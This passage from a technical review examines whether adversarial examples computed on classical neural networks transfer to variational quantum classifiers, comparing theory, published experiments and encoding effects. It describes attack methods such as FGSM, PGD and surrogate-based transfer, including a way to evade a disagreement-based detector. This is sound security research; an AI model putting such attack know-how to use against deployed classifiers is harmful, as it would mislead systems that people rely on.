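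Their two kernel machines are harder to reconcile with the theory. The transferred perturbations were no better aligned with these models' gradients than random perturbations were, yet they still had an effect. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks could succeed without a useful gradient against random forests, which combine many decision trees. In one tree, a rule labeled an image as an eight if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002. Such a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, but an attack that raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed its output. Gradient alignment at the clean input is a good guide to transfer when the target is smooth and the perturbation is small, but an attack can also succeed by crossing a threshold that doesn't affect the gradient there.

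### Fragile features that models share

Two models trained separately could in principle have unrelated gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain why they often don't. In their framework, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With the two classes labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

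$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if that correlation stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Many useful features are not robust. For example, a faint texture may be typical of one class, but a small perturbation can erase or reverse it. Ordinary training still rewards a model for using such features because they improve accuracy. If two models learn the same fragile feature, the gradients of both point partly along it, so a perturbation that reverses the feature to attack one model also harms the other.

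To show that such features carry real information, the researchers built a training set in which these features were the only useful guide to the label. They took each CIFAR10 image, added a small perturbation that made a trained network assign it to another class, and relabeled the image as that class. To a person, the new set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. When the new classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7%. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns typical of the new class.

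In a further experiment on transfer, five kinds of network were trained on a dataset of this sort made with a ResNet-50. Those that learned the most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five networks are a small sample, but the result fits well with the explanation that a network is vulnerable to attacks on ResNet-50's fragile features if it readily picks up those features.

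Some adversarial examples don't exploit non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations of this kind. They didn't transfer, and a classifier couldn't learn anything useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" because they depend on blind spots in one model's trained weights. An attack that finds a bug in the surrogate probably won't fool any other model.

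The explanation implies that transfer to a quantum target depends on which fragile features the circuit has learned. Training both models on the same data makes them likely to share some of these features, but the architecture also matters, and West and colleagues suspected that quantum models learn different features from classical ones.

### Examples that fool many quantum classifiers

A separate line of theory asks whether adversarial examples must exist for quantum classifiers at all. Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, considered $k$ classifiers that each receive a state of $n$ qubits. Write $\eta$ for the largest allowed change to the quantum state, to keep it apart from the pixel budget $\varepsilon$. Their theorem guarantees that at least a share $R_0$ of all inputs are vulnerable for every one of the classifiers if

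$$\eta^2 \ge \frac{4}{2^n} \ln\left[\frac{2k}{\mu_{\min}(1-R_0)}\right]$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the error rate of the most accurate classifier. The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure: if a set of states makes up a fixed share of the space, nearly every other state lies very close to it. The states that a classifier gets wrong form such a set. For several classifiers, the proof adds up the shares of inputs that lie too far from each error set and makes $\eta$ large enough to keep the total below $1-R_0$.

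Suppose there are eight classifiers, the best has an error rate of 5%, and we want half of all inputs to be vulnerable. With 8 qubits, the perturbation strength $\eta$ must be about 0.32, compared with 0.26 for a single classifier. With 20 qubits, it must be about 0.005, compared with 0.004. Gong and Deng say that extra classifiers increase the required perturbation strength by $O(\ln k / 2^n)$. In the inequality, this term is added to $\eta^2$, so $\eta$ itself shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{2^n}$, though still exponentially in the number of qubits.

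The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Formally, they follow the Haar measure on the group $SU(2^n)$, and $\eta$ is a Hilbert–Schmidt distance. Encoded images are not spread this way. Amplitude encoding, for example, turns pixel values into nonnegative real amplitudes. Gong and Deng note that real data may occupy only a tiny part of the space, which could leave room for defenses. According to *QShield* (2026), Liao and colleagues found that for states generated by a smooth process, the perturbation needed to cause an error shrinks only polynomially as the system grows.

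An input counts as a "universal adversarial example" if it lies within $\eta$ of each classifier's error set, but the nearby error may be a different state for each classifier. The theorem's inequality holds even when no state fools all $k$ classifiers, a case that the proof treats explicitly. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that one perturbed input will fool them all, which a transfer attack requires. If the classifiers share some errors, a stronger guarantee follows, because the proof can treat the shared errors as the error set of a single classifier.

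In simulations, Gong and Deng trained eight quantum classifiers of different designs on 16×16 MNIST digits and produced altered ones and nines that fooled all eight. In another task, the inputs were quantum states of a chain of interacting magnets. With perturbations of strength 0.18, 37% of the test states fooled all three classifiers in a group. The share was lower, but still substantial, when the attacker knew only one of the three. Before any attack, all eight classifiers misclassified five of the 100 test states. These attacks transferred from one quantum model to another, and they altered the encoded state directly by rotating individual qubits slightly. An attacker who can only edit pixels usually can't reproduce such a change.

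Anil, Vinod and Narayan (2024), in *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, studied changes to the pixels themselves. They proved that under amplitude encoding, adding one sufficiently large pattern to all inputs makes the classifier assign every input to the pattern's own class. For 256 pixels, their formula requires a pattern about 1,000 times as long as the normalized input, even if the classifier is completely certain about the pattern's class. A pattern that large effectively replaces the image. They stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so much smaller patterns may work.

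### What the encoding lets a classical attacker do

An attacker who edits only the classical input can produce only the states that the encoding allows. If each feature sets the angle of one qubit, a change to the input rotates each qubit separately and can't entangle them. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* (Dowling, West et al., 2024) proves that quantum classifiers have some protection against such attackers. It considers weak perturbations, attacks confined to a few qubits, and universal attacks that use one perturbation for many inputs.

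Quantum gates preserve the overlap between states, which protects the classifier against weak perturbations. If the clean and attacked inputs have overlap $F$ after encoding, they still have it at the end of the circuit, so no measurement probability can differ between them by more than $\sqrt{1-F}$. For amplitude encoding, this limit is at most $\|\delta\|_2/\|x\|_2$, the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image. For a 28×28 digit whose pixel vector has length 9, a budget of 0.1 per pixel limits the perturbation to length 2.8, so a class probability can change by at most 0.31. In a two-class task, such an image is safe from every attack within the budget, transferred or white-box, if the classifier gives the correct class a probability above 0.81.

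The same pixel budget protects far less under angle encoding. If each of the 784 pixels rotated its own qubit by an angle equal to the pixel value, the perturbation could reduce the overlap to 0.14, and the limit on the change in probability would be 0.93. The overlap can fall this far because it is the product of 784 single-qubit overlaps, each slightly below 1.

A classifier is protected against attacks on a few qubits if its circuit is insufficiently scrambling, meaning that it doesn't spread the influence of those qubits widely enough to reach the measurement. This gives limited protection against FGSM, which changes nearly every feature. A circuit that blocks a qubit's influence on the output also can't make much use of that qubit's data.

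Dowling and colleagues showed that a classifier is protected against universal attacks, which apply the same perturbation to every input, if its circuit is chaotic enough that the final measurement corresponds to a very complicated measurement of the encoded input. Scrambling, which spreads a qubit's influence over the whole register, isn't enough on its own. Clifford circuits, a restricted class that classical computers can simulate efficiently, can scramble, but the corresponding measurement of the input remains a simple product of one-qubit measurements. Rotating one qubit by half a turn about a suitable axis then reverses the score of every input. This is a large change, but an attacker can choose it without knowing the individual input.

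A chaotic circuit that protects a classifier against universal attacks also scrambles, so the protection against attacks on a few qubits may not hold. Neither protection applies to a typical transfer attack, which changes nearly all the features and computes a new perturbation for each input. Only the overlap limit remains, and it is useful when the encoded state changes little and the classifier is confident.

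### Why a surrogate may miss an adversarial example

The one-qubit target has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, but FGSM on the misaligned surrogate doesn't find it. With two features, there are four possible combinations of up and down moves, and only moving both up changes the target's prediction. With 784 features, there are $2^{784}$ combinations. An existence theorem can establish that a misclassified state lies nearby without identifying the combination that leads to it or showing that an ordinary image can encode it. An image may not be able to encode that state because, with one feature per qubit, ten features set only ten angles, whereas a general ten-qubit state takes 2,046 real numbers to describe.

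Finding the right direction can take many circuit runs, even for an attacker who knows every parameter of the target. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *When cheap gradients fail*, analyzed how many runs it takes to measure an input gradient on a quantum computer, where each feature requires its own pair of shifted circuits and each circuit must be run many times. If the allowed length of the perturbation grows with the square root of the number of features $d$, as it does when the change to each pixel has a fixed limit, a one-step attack needs on the order of $d^{5/2}$ circuit runs to stay equally effective. Going from 16×16 to 28×28 images would multiply the number of runs by about 16. Computing a classical network's gradient takes at most about five times as much computation as a single prediction, whatever the size of the input.

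The difficulty of computing gradients protects a classifier only if its circuit is too hard to simulate classically. Otherwise, as Li and colleagues point out, a white-box attacker can simulate the circuit and compute the gradient in the ordinary way. They also argue that a black-box attacker needs at least as much computation as a white-box one. That may be true of a query attack that estimates the target's gradient, but a transfer attack uses the classical surrogate's gradient instead, which is easy to compute. The attack succeeds only to the extent that the two models have learned to respond to the same changes in the data.

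## Experiments between classical networks and variational quantum classifiers

Three early experiments disagree on whether a VQC fails on the same inputs as a classical network. Lu and colleagues (2020) concluded that classical attacks do carry over, while West and colleagues (2022) and Wu, Adermann and colleagues (2023), in *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning*, concluded that they mostly don't. Newer papers still repeat the test from these experiments and cite their conclusions. All three experiments simulated their circuits and loaded the data by amplitude encoding, so differences in hardware or encoding can't explain the disagreement.

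### The first transfer to a quantum target

Lu and colleagues attacked their 40-layer VQC, which classifies 16×16-pixel images of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. They trained two surrogates on MNIST, a convolutional network and a fully connected feedforward network. On clean test images, the surrogates scored 98.9% and 99.9%, and the VQC scored about 92%. They generated the perturbations with FGSM, the basic iterative method, and the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues.

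| Surrogate | Attack (steps × step size) | Surrogate's accuracy under attack | VQC's accuracy under attack | VQC's drop in points | VQC's retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| convolutional | basic iterative (50 × 0.01) | 0.07% | 66.4% | 25.6 | 72% |
| convolutional | FGSM (1 × 0.3) | 0.6% | 51.6% | 40.4 | 56% |
| convolutional | momentum (10 × 0.06) | 0.7% | 62.3% | 29.7 | 68% |
| feedforward | basic iterative (50 × 0.01) | 0.6% | 68.1% | 23.9 | 74% |
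| feedforward | FGSM (1 × 0.3) | 1.0% | 56.8% | 35.2 | 62% |
| feedforward | momentum (10 × 0.06) | 0.8% | 59.9% | 32.1 | 65% |

The retention figures can be calculated from the other columns. The 0.07% in the first row is probably a misprint for 0.7%, because the paper also reports that the surrogate dropped 98.2 points from 98.9%.

The choice of surrogate made little difference, at most about five points for the same attack. FGSM did the most damage with both surrogates. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that single-step attacks often transfer better than iterative ones, but the perturbation budgets may also explain it. FGSM moved each pixel by 0.3. With fifty steps of 0.01, the iterative attack could move a pixel by up to 0.5, but the paper's appendix gives ten steps, which would limit the change to 0.1, a third of FGSM's budget.

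Lu and colleagues found it "a bit surprising" that so many examples transferred between such different models. They acknowledged that the transfer rate might be lower than between two classical networks, and they expected a quantum surrogate to achieve a higher one.

A pixel change of 0.3 is very large for an amplitude-encoded digit. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a typical MNIST digit has a root-mean-square pixel value of about 0.32. A perturbation that moves every pixel by 0.3 therefore has nearly the same norm as the image, although clipping at black and white reduces it. Random pixel changes of that size might also cause errors, but Lu and colleagues tested random noise on the qubits and not on the pixels, so their results don't show how many of the 40 points came from the surrogate's gradient.

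In their white-box experiments, one FGSM step of 0.05, applied after normalization, reduced the four-digit classifier's accuracy to zero. The transferred FGSM step was about 0.06 in the same units. Attacks transferred from the classical surrogates thus lowered accuracy by less than half as much as a white-box attack of similar size.

### Weak transfer one way, strong transfer the other

West and colleagues wanted to test larger circuits on images at their original size. Their main quantum models, QVC200 and QVC500, have 200 and 500 layers and between 6,000 and 18,000 trainable parameters. The classical models are much larger, with about a million parameters in ConvNet, a convolutional network, and about ten million in ResNet18, a standard image classifier.

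They chose four tasks. Two used all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing. The others were telling ships from trucks in CIFAR10 and deciding whether the person in a Celeb-A photograph has black hair. The VQCs started behind the classical networks, especially on clothing:

| Accuracy before attack | ConvNet | ResNet18 | QVC200 | QVC500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
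| MNIST | 100% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.2% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR10, two classes | 94.4% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Celeb-A | 81.6% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 78.0% |

For each task, the researchers attacked 250 test images using ConvNet's gradients and tested the resulting images on ResNet18 and QVC200. They then repeated this with QVC200's gradients, testing on QVC500 and the two classical networks. They used PGD, FGSM and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, at a range of budgets extending beyond 0.2.

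The attacks computed on ConvNet quickly reduced the accuracy of both classical networks. QVC200 was far more robust to them and kept what West and colleagues call "reasonable accuracies" even at budgets above 0.2. The attacks computed on QVC200 sharply reduced its own accuracy and fooled both classical networks. They also transferred to QVC500, though less strongly than attacks transferred between the two classical networks. All three attack methods produced this pattern.

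The paper presents the accuracies under attack as curves, so the size of each effect is less certain than its direction. Sampling error also matters, since an accuracy of 74% measured on 250 images has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

West and colleagues suggest that attacks transferred only moderately between the two VQCs because both circuits have the same design and differ only in depth. In classical experiments, however, a shared design usually helps an attack transfer, as Papernot and colleagues found with digits. The two circuits' moderate agreement on which perturbations are harmful is also weak evidence that quantum models share a distinct set of features.

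### Sleeves, trouser legs and hair

West and colleagues based their explanation on pictures of the perturbations. PGD on the classical networks produced fine, intricate patterns that mean nothing to a person. On QVC500, with the same budget of 0.1, it produced recognizable changes. It filled the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers, added sleeves to a T-shirt, removed them from a jumper, and lightened or darkened people's hair.

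They inferred that the VQCs had learned meaningful, large-scale features, while the classical networks relied on the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. This would explain the transfer results in both directions, because an attack on ConvNet would alter fragile patterns that the VQC doesn't use, while an attack on the VQC would alter the shape of the garment, which matters to every model.

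West and colleagues also proposed a third category of feature, besides robust and non-robust ones, called "classically intractable" features. Quantum models use these features but classical networks don't detect them, so an attack computed on a classical network can't target them. They may still be fragile. West and colleagues judged that their own VQCs relied on fragile features of this kind, because attacks from quantum models fooled the VQCs and attacks from classical models mostly did not. They expected this gap to widen with larger quantum classifiers.

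A meaningful-looking perturbation isn't evidence of robustness, however, because it shows the direction in which the loss rises but not how far an attacker must go. For example, a classical program could compare a picture with the average T-shirt and the average jumper and choose the closer one. The gradient of its score is the difference between the two averages, which looks like a pair of sleeves. A tiny change may still alter the program's answer if the picture lies close to the boundary between the classes. Similarly, PGD on QVC200's own gradients quickly reduced its accuracy, even though the perturbations looked meaningful.

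The mathematics of amplitude encoding offers another explanation for the broad patterns. The encoded state is the image divided by its length, so the formula for a VQC's score reduces to

$$s_k(x) = \frac{x^{\mathsf T} A_k x}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad \nabla s_k(x) = \frac{2}{\|x\|^2}\big(A_k x - s_k(x)\,x\big)$$

where $A_k$ is a symmetric matrix that training determines for class $k$. Adding layers changes the possible entries of $A_k$, but the score is always a quadratic expression in the pixels divided by the squared length of the image. If $A_k x$ varies smoothly from one pixel to the next, the gradient looks like a blurred garment, and a ConvNet perturbation that raises one pixel and lowers its neighbor mostly cancels out. A classical model with the same formula would resist the attack in the same way.

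This also makes "intractable" misleading for circuits of this size. For a 784-pixel image, each $A_k$ has at most 307,720 distinct entries, which an ordinary computer can easily store. West and colleagues trained and attacked the VQCs on classical computers. An attacker could do the same, or fit a quadratic classifier as the surrogate. The experiment supports the narrower claim that ConvNet and ResNet18 didn't learn to rely on the features that the VQCs used.

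One-way transfer also occurs between purely classical models. Awad and colleagues found that attacks from standard networks did much less damage to adversarially trained networks than attacks from adversarially trained networks did to standard ones. Demontis and colleagues found that simple classifiers tend to be better surrogates and harder targets than complex ones. QVC200 has less than 1% as many parameters as ConvNet, so the one-way transfer between them might reflect this difference in complexity. Islam and Shihavuddin later traced one-way transfer in their own data to a badly fitted surrogate.

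Some attacks counted as successful against classical networks may not have caused errors. West and colleagues note that filling in the gap between trouser legs would change the true label if the perturbation were strong enough. At a budget of 0.2 or 0.3, a T-shirt with added sleeves may look like a jumper, in which case a classical network that calls it a jumper is right. Asking people to label the attacked images would show whether the true labels had changed.

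The most useful additional control for testing the explanation would be a classical target that resembles the VQC, with normalized inputs, a quadratic score, a similar number of parameters and about the same clean accuracy. If ConvNet's attacks failed on that model too, the VQC's resistance would not need a quantum explanation. Random perturbations of the same size would show whether the transferred attacks harm the VQC more than noise does. Testing other surrogates would also help, because ConvNet was the only source of classical attacks on the VQCs. The large-scale structure of the VQCs' perturbations isn't unique to quantum models either, since the paper's supplement shows similar structure beginning to appear in perturbations from adversarially trained ConvNets.

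### Adversarial training and an attack detector

West and colleagues also trained QVC200 on adversarial examples from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Half of each training batch was clean and half was attacked, with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The training barely changed accuracy under attacks computed on ConvNet. Under attacks computed on QVC200, accuracy improved but stayed below its clean level, and the attack budget used in training mattered little. Accuracy improved only negligibly under attacks computed on QVC500.

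The first result arose because ConvNet's attacks already did the VQC little harm, so adversarial training had little to repair. This is a reason not to spend computation on defending a VQC against this surrogate, as West and colleagues say, but it doesn't show that adversarial training fails for quantum models in general. The contrast between the two quantum sources is more informative, because it suggests that the training protected QVC200 from the perturbations used in training, or similar ones, but that attacks generated on a second circuit could still produce others that work.

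Lu and colleagues had obtained a large improvement in a much easier setting. Their adversarially trained ten-layer VQC reached more than 98% accuracy on both clean images and images attacked with the basic iterative method. They warned that such a classifier may not do as well against a different attack. They also expected the training to help more against white-box attacks than black-box ones, because it can make the target's gradients uninformative without removing its errors, which an attacker can still find using a surrogate.

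If classical attacks fool a classical network and leave a VQC unmoved, the two models should disagree about an attacked image. West and colleagues turned this idea into a detector that raises an alarm whenever the models give different answers. They tested it on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images attacked by various methods at various strengths. On Fashion-MNIST, the results were:

| Models compared | Attacked images flagged, per 1,000 | Clean images flagged, per 1,000 |
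|---|---|---|
| ConvNet and QVC500 | 736 | 227 |
| ResNet18 and QVC500 | 795 | 234 |

Most of the false alarms were unavoidable with these models. ConvNet classifies 93.2% of clean images correctly and QVC500 only 74%, so the two must disagree on at least about 19% of them. West and colleagues present the detector as a concept and say it needs quantum models with clean accuracy close to 100%.

The false alarms would overwhelm a real system in which attacks are rare. If one input in 100 were an attack, then out of 10,000 inputs the ConvNet version would flag about 74 of the 100 attacked images and about 2,250 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 3% of the alarms would be genuine. An attacker who knew about the detector could also compute the perturbation on ConvNet and a simulated VQC together, pushing both towards the same wrong class. The test also doesn't show whether the second model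 needs to be quantum. A classical network that was 74% accurate and made different mistakes from ConvNet's might work just as well.

### Radio signals

Wu and colleagues ran the experiment on radio signals instead of images. A radio transmitter encodes data by varying a wave, and the receiver needs the method of variation, called the modulation, to decode it. A classifier can identify the modulation from the signal. An attacker can try to mislead the classifier by broadcasting a weak signal of their own.

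Each recorded signal has 256 values, which fit into the amplitudes of eight qubits. The VQC has 30 layers, and the surrogate is a small convolutional network with about 133,000 parameters. The researchers trained both models on 5,000 signals per class and tested them on 500 per class. With two kinds of modulation, the models were about equally accurate. With three, the convolutional network scored 96.7% and the VQC 81.2%. On a second task, the convolutional network scored 99.8% and the VQC 90.2% at separating artificial square, sawtooth and triangle waves.

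Wu and colleagues measured attack strength by the perturbation-to-signal ratio, $10\log_{10}(P/S)$, where $P$ is the perturbation's power and $S$ is the signal's power. This relative measure suits amplitude encoding. At −20 dB, the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power and a tenth of its norm.

The results resembled those of West and colleagues. PGD examples computed on the VQC reduced the convolutional network's accuracy on three modulations from 96.7% to 43.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. When the examples were computed on the convolutional network instead, the VQC's accuracy "remains relatively stable" as the attacks grow stronger. FGSM and a universal attack showed the same pattern. Under white-box attack, the VQC was only slightly more robust than the convolutional network, and its accuracy fell substantially as the attacks grew stronger.

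The quantum classifier still resisted attacks transferred from the convolutional network after two changes to its circuit. The first replaced exact amplitude encoding, which took 973 gates on average, with a shallow trained circuit that approximated the encoded state with 155 gates. This lowered accuracy on three modulations from 81.2% to 77.5%. The second added simulated noise to this version's qubits, which lowered its clean accuracy much further. The transferred attacks still had little effect, but the lower clean accuracy makes this weaker evidence of robustness.

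The attacks may also have been relatively mild. In the study's experiments on detecting attacks with a statistical test, the strongest PGD perturbations were at −15 dB. At that ratio, the overlap limit from the previous section means that no measurement probability of the exactly encoded VQC can change by more than 0.18, whatever the attacker knows. For comparison, a pixel budget of 0.1 on a typical MNIST digit is about −10 dB before clipping, and the budget of 0.3 that Lu and colleagues used is close to 0 dB.

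The same statistical test, which compares the values in an attacked signal with those in genuine signals, flagged 28.1% of the PGD examples computed on the convolutional network at −15 dB, but only 2.4% of those computed on the VQC. This result complicates the idea that perturbations from quantum models are the visible ones. However, the test ignores the order of the values, so it can miss a change of shape that a person would notice at once.

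### A quantum residual network

The most recent of these tests, from April 2026, is in *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection*, by Khatun, Karim and Usman. Classical residual networks have shortcuts that let data skip a layer. In this circuit, an extra qubit controls whether a block of gates acts on the data. Ignoring the extra qubit afterwards leaves the data in a mixture of two states, one that skipped the block and one that passed through it:

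$$\mathcal{E}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}\,\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}\,W\rho W^\dagger$$

Here $\rho$ describes the state before the block, $W$ is the block's gates, and $\beta$ is a trainable number. When $\beta$ is zero, the block does nothing.

On the ten MNIST digits, 30 ordinary layers followed by five such blocks classified about 80% of test images correctly, compared with 65% for the ordinary layers alone. The whole circuit needs about 1,400 gates. By the same count, the 200-layer VQC of West and colleagues needs 8,000 gates and reaches 85% accuracy.

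Khatun and colleagues attacked this classifier with FGSM only. Accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew when they used the circuit's own gradients, but stayed "largely stable" when the examples came from a classical network. They attribute the difference to decision boundaries that aren't aligned with those of classical models, and also suggest that the residual blocks make the boundaries smoother. They don't measure gradient alignment or smoothness directly. They describe the surrogate only as a classical neural network, so the transfer attack may also have failed because of the surrogate's architecture or how well it was trained.

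The new design is less independent of the earlier ones than it looks. A mixture of two states still gives a score that is quadratic in the normalized pixels, because each state contributes a quadratic term. The classifiers of West and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Khatun and colleagues therefore all belong to the same family of functions. Muhammad Usman also co-wrote all three papers.

### How one drop supports two conclusions

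| | Lu and colleagues | West and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Khatun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input values | 256 | 784 or 3,072 | 256 | 784 |
| Classes | 4 | 10 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 10 |
| VQC's clean accuracy | 92% | 74–83% (QVC200) | 81% (three modulations) | 80% |
| Surrogate | convolutional or feedforward network | ConvNet, about 1 million parameters | convolutional network, 133,000 parameters | a classical neural network |
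| Attack strength | 0.3 for FGSM | from 0 to above 0.2 | measured relative to signal power | range of FGSM budgets |
| VQC under transferred attack | 52–68% | "reasonable accuracies" | "relatively stable" | "largely stable" |
| Conclusion | attacks transfer | VQC resists | VQC resists | VQC resists |

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest, because the studies judge the VQC's losses by different standards. Lu and colleagues asked whether a perturbation from a classical network could harm a quantum classifier at all, so a loss of 24 to 40 points counts as transfer. West and colleagues asked whether a VQC holds up better than another classical network would. By that standard, Lu and colleagues' results look like resistance, because the same examples reduced the surrogates to about 1% accuracy while the VQC kept more than half of its correct answers.

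If QVC200 lost 25 points of accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.2, it would still classify 58% of the digits correctly. That is a "reasonable" accuracy for a ten-class task if ConvNet's accuracy is close to zero, but Lu and colleagues would have called the same drop a successful attack.

Clean accuracy also affects the comparison. On ships and trucks, QVC200's clean accuracy was only about 26 percentage points above chance. A curve that levels off at 60% would look stable even though the attack had removed most of that margin.

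To interpret the drop in accuracy, we would need to know how much accuracy falls under random changes of the same size and under a white-box attack with the same budget. The FGSM attack from Lu and colleagues' convolutional surrogate lowered the VQC's accuracy by 40 points, and a white-box attack of similar size lowered it by all 92. If random changes had no effect, the transferred attack achieved 44% of the possible damage. If random changes lowered accuracy by 20 points, it achieved only 28% of the damage that depends on choosing the right direction. Both figures are compatible with the published results, and both indicate partial transfer.

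Results can also appear to disagree because of the perturbation budget, since the same VQC could look vulnerable near 0 dB and robust at −15 dB. Attacks near 0 dB, like the FGSM attacks of Lu and colleagues, can move an amplitude-encoded state almost anywhere, so even a poorly aligned perturbation may cross a decision boundary. At −15 dB, an attack is unlikely to succeed unless the perturbation is fairly well aligned or the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

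### Results from other groups

Anil and colleagues provide independent support for resistance. They computed universal perturbations on a convolutional network and applied them to quantum classifiers of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, with two and four classes. The perturbations did not transfer, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST. A universal perturbation has to work for every image, which makes the attack harder than PGD or FGSM, so its failure is weaker evidence of resistance to attacks tailored to each input.

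A model that resists attacks transferred from a classical surrogate can still be seriously vulnerable to attacks computed on the model itself. In the experiments of Nowmi and colleagues, a hybrid quantum model was substantially more vulnerable than a classical network to FGSM and PGD when the attacker had full access. Amplitude encoding, which appears to stop transferred perturbations, gave the hybrid model its best clean accuracy on MNIST, 92.6%, but that accuracy collapsed under these direct attacks. Marchiori and Conti (2025) also examine the adversarial robustness of quantum models in *ATTAQ*, presented at a workshop on dependable computing.

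Claims that quantum models resist classical attacks nevertheless go further than the experiments support. Dowling and colleagues, including West and Usman, say in the version of their proof published in January 2026 that researchers have already found quantum models to be empirically robust to classical adversaries. Other designs behave differently. In *RobQuNNs* (2024), FGSM examples transferred readily in both directions between a convolutional network and hybrids that use small quantum circuits as image filters. Wendlinger and colleagues found that classical attacks transferred well to a re-upload circuit but poorly to an amplitude-encoded one. Attacks computed on their amplitude-encoded model also failed on every other model they tried, which contradicts the strong quantum-to-classical transfer that West and colleagues reported.

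## How encoding, regularization and symmetry change transfer

Wendlinger and colleagues trained two quantum classifiers with the same number of qubits and layers on the same images. Attacks computed on classical networks fooled only one of them. The two circuits encode the pixels differently, and the encoding determines which functions of the pixels each circuit can compute.

### Amplitude encoding gives a quadratic score

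Like the circuits of West and colleagues, any amplitude-encoded circuit gives class $k$ the score $s_k(x) = x^{\mathsf T} A_k x/\|x\|^2$, where training determines the symmetric matrix $A_k$. Taking the dot product of the image with the score's gradient gives

$$x\cdot\nabla s_k(x) = \frac{2}{\|x\|^2}\Big(x^{\mathsf T} A_k x - s_k(x)\,\|x\|^2\Big) = 0$$

The gradient is therefore orthogonal to the image, and multiplying every pixel by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. The loss depends on the pixels only through the scores, so its gradient is also orthogonal to the image. Because pixel values are never negative, the loss gradient can't have the same sign on every bright pixel. An effective attack has to brighten some parts of a symbol and darken others, or brighten the black background, where orthogonality doesn't constrain the gradient.

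For example, suppose a one-qubit circuit gives a two-pixel image the score $(x_1^2 - x_2^2)/(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, and a positive score means class A. The image $(0.6, 0.5)$ scores 0.18. An attack based on a surrogate that associates class A with bright images would darken both pixels by 0.1, which raises the target's score to 0.22 and makes the target more confident in class A. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second by the same amount lowers the score to −0.18 and changes the prediction.

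### Re-upload encoding gives a Fourier series

In a re-upload circuit, each encoding gate rotates a qubit by an angle proportional to a feature $x$. Mathematically, the rotation multiplies one part of the state by $e^{-ix/2}$ and the other by $e^{ix/2}$. After $L$ such gates, every amplitude is a sum of terms of the form $e^{-i\lambda x}$, with $\lambda$ between $-L/2$ and $L/2$. The measurement multiplies amplitudes by complex conjugates of amplitudes, which subtracts one $\lambda$ from another. The differences are whole numbers from $-L$ to $L$, so the output is a Fourier series, a weighted sum of waves:

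$$f(x) = \sum_{\omega\in\Omega} c_\omega e^{i\omega\cdot x} = \sum_{\omega\in\Omega_+} a_\omega\cos(\omega\cdot x) + b_\omega\sin(\omega\cdot x)$$

With several features, each frequency $\omega$ is a vector with one entry per feature, and $\Omega_+$ contains one vector from each pair $\omega$ and $-\omega$. The encoding gates fix the set of frequencies, and the trainable gates determine the coefficients. If each feature also has a trainable weight, as in Wendlinger and colleagues' circuit, training also changes the frequencies. The one-qubit target described earlier, with output $\cos(w\cdot x)$, has only the frequencies $w$ and $-w$.

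Many combinations of gates produce the same frequency. Landman, Thabet and colleagues (2022), in *Classically Approximating Variational Quantum Machine Learning with Random Fourier Features*, note that $L$ gates produce $2^{2L}$ differences but only $2L+1$ distinct ones. In their simulations of random circuits, the frequencies produced by the most combinations tended to have the largest coefficients. With 200 gates loading one feature, frequencies above 100 contributed almost nothing.

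A re-upload circuit's Fourier series generally changes when the whole image becomes brighter or darker, while an amplitude-encoded circuit's quadratic score does not. An attack that relies on changing overall brightness can therefore transfer from a convolutional network to a re-upload circuit, but not to an amplitude-encoded one.

### Classical copies of quantum models

A Fourier series is a classical function, so a classical model with the right frequencies and coefficients can reproduce the circuit. Schreiber, Eisert and Meyer (2022), in *Classical surrogates for quantum learning models*, call such a copy a "classical surrogate". The term is narrower than "surrogate model" in the study of attacks because the copy must match a trained quantum model. With high probability, the largest difference between their outputs over all possible inputs must be at most a chosen tolerance $\tau$. The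 copying process must also be efficient.

Schreiber and colleagues evaluate the quantum model on a grid of inputs and solve a least-squares problem for the coefficients of the classical copy. Each feature needs $2\omega_{\max}+1$ grid values, where $\omega_{\max}$ is its highest frequency, and the grid contains every combination of these values. The copy can also be trained directly on labeled data. On three regression problems, a copy trained this way always reached a lower training loss than the quantum models, and they saw no quantum advantage on test data.

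Perturbations computed on an accurate copy would be nearly as good as white-box ones. The copy and the original have the same highest frequency, so Bernstein's inequality limits the error in each entry of the copy's gradient to $\omega_{\max}\tau$.

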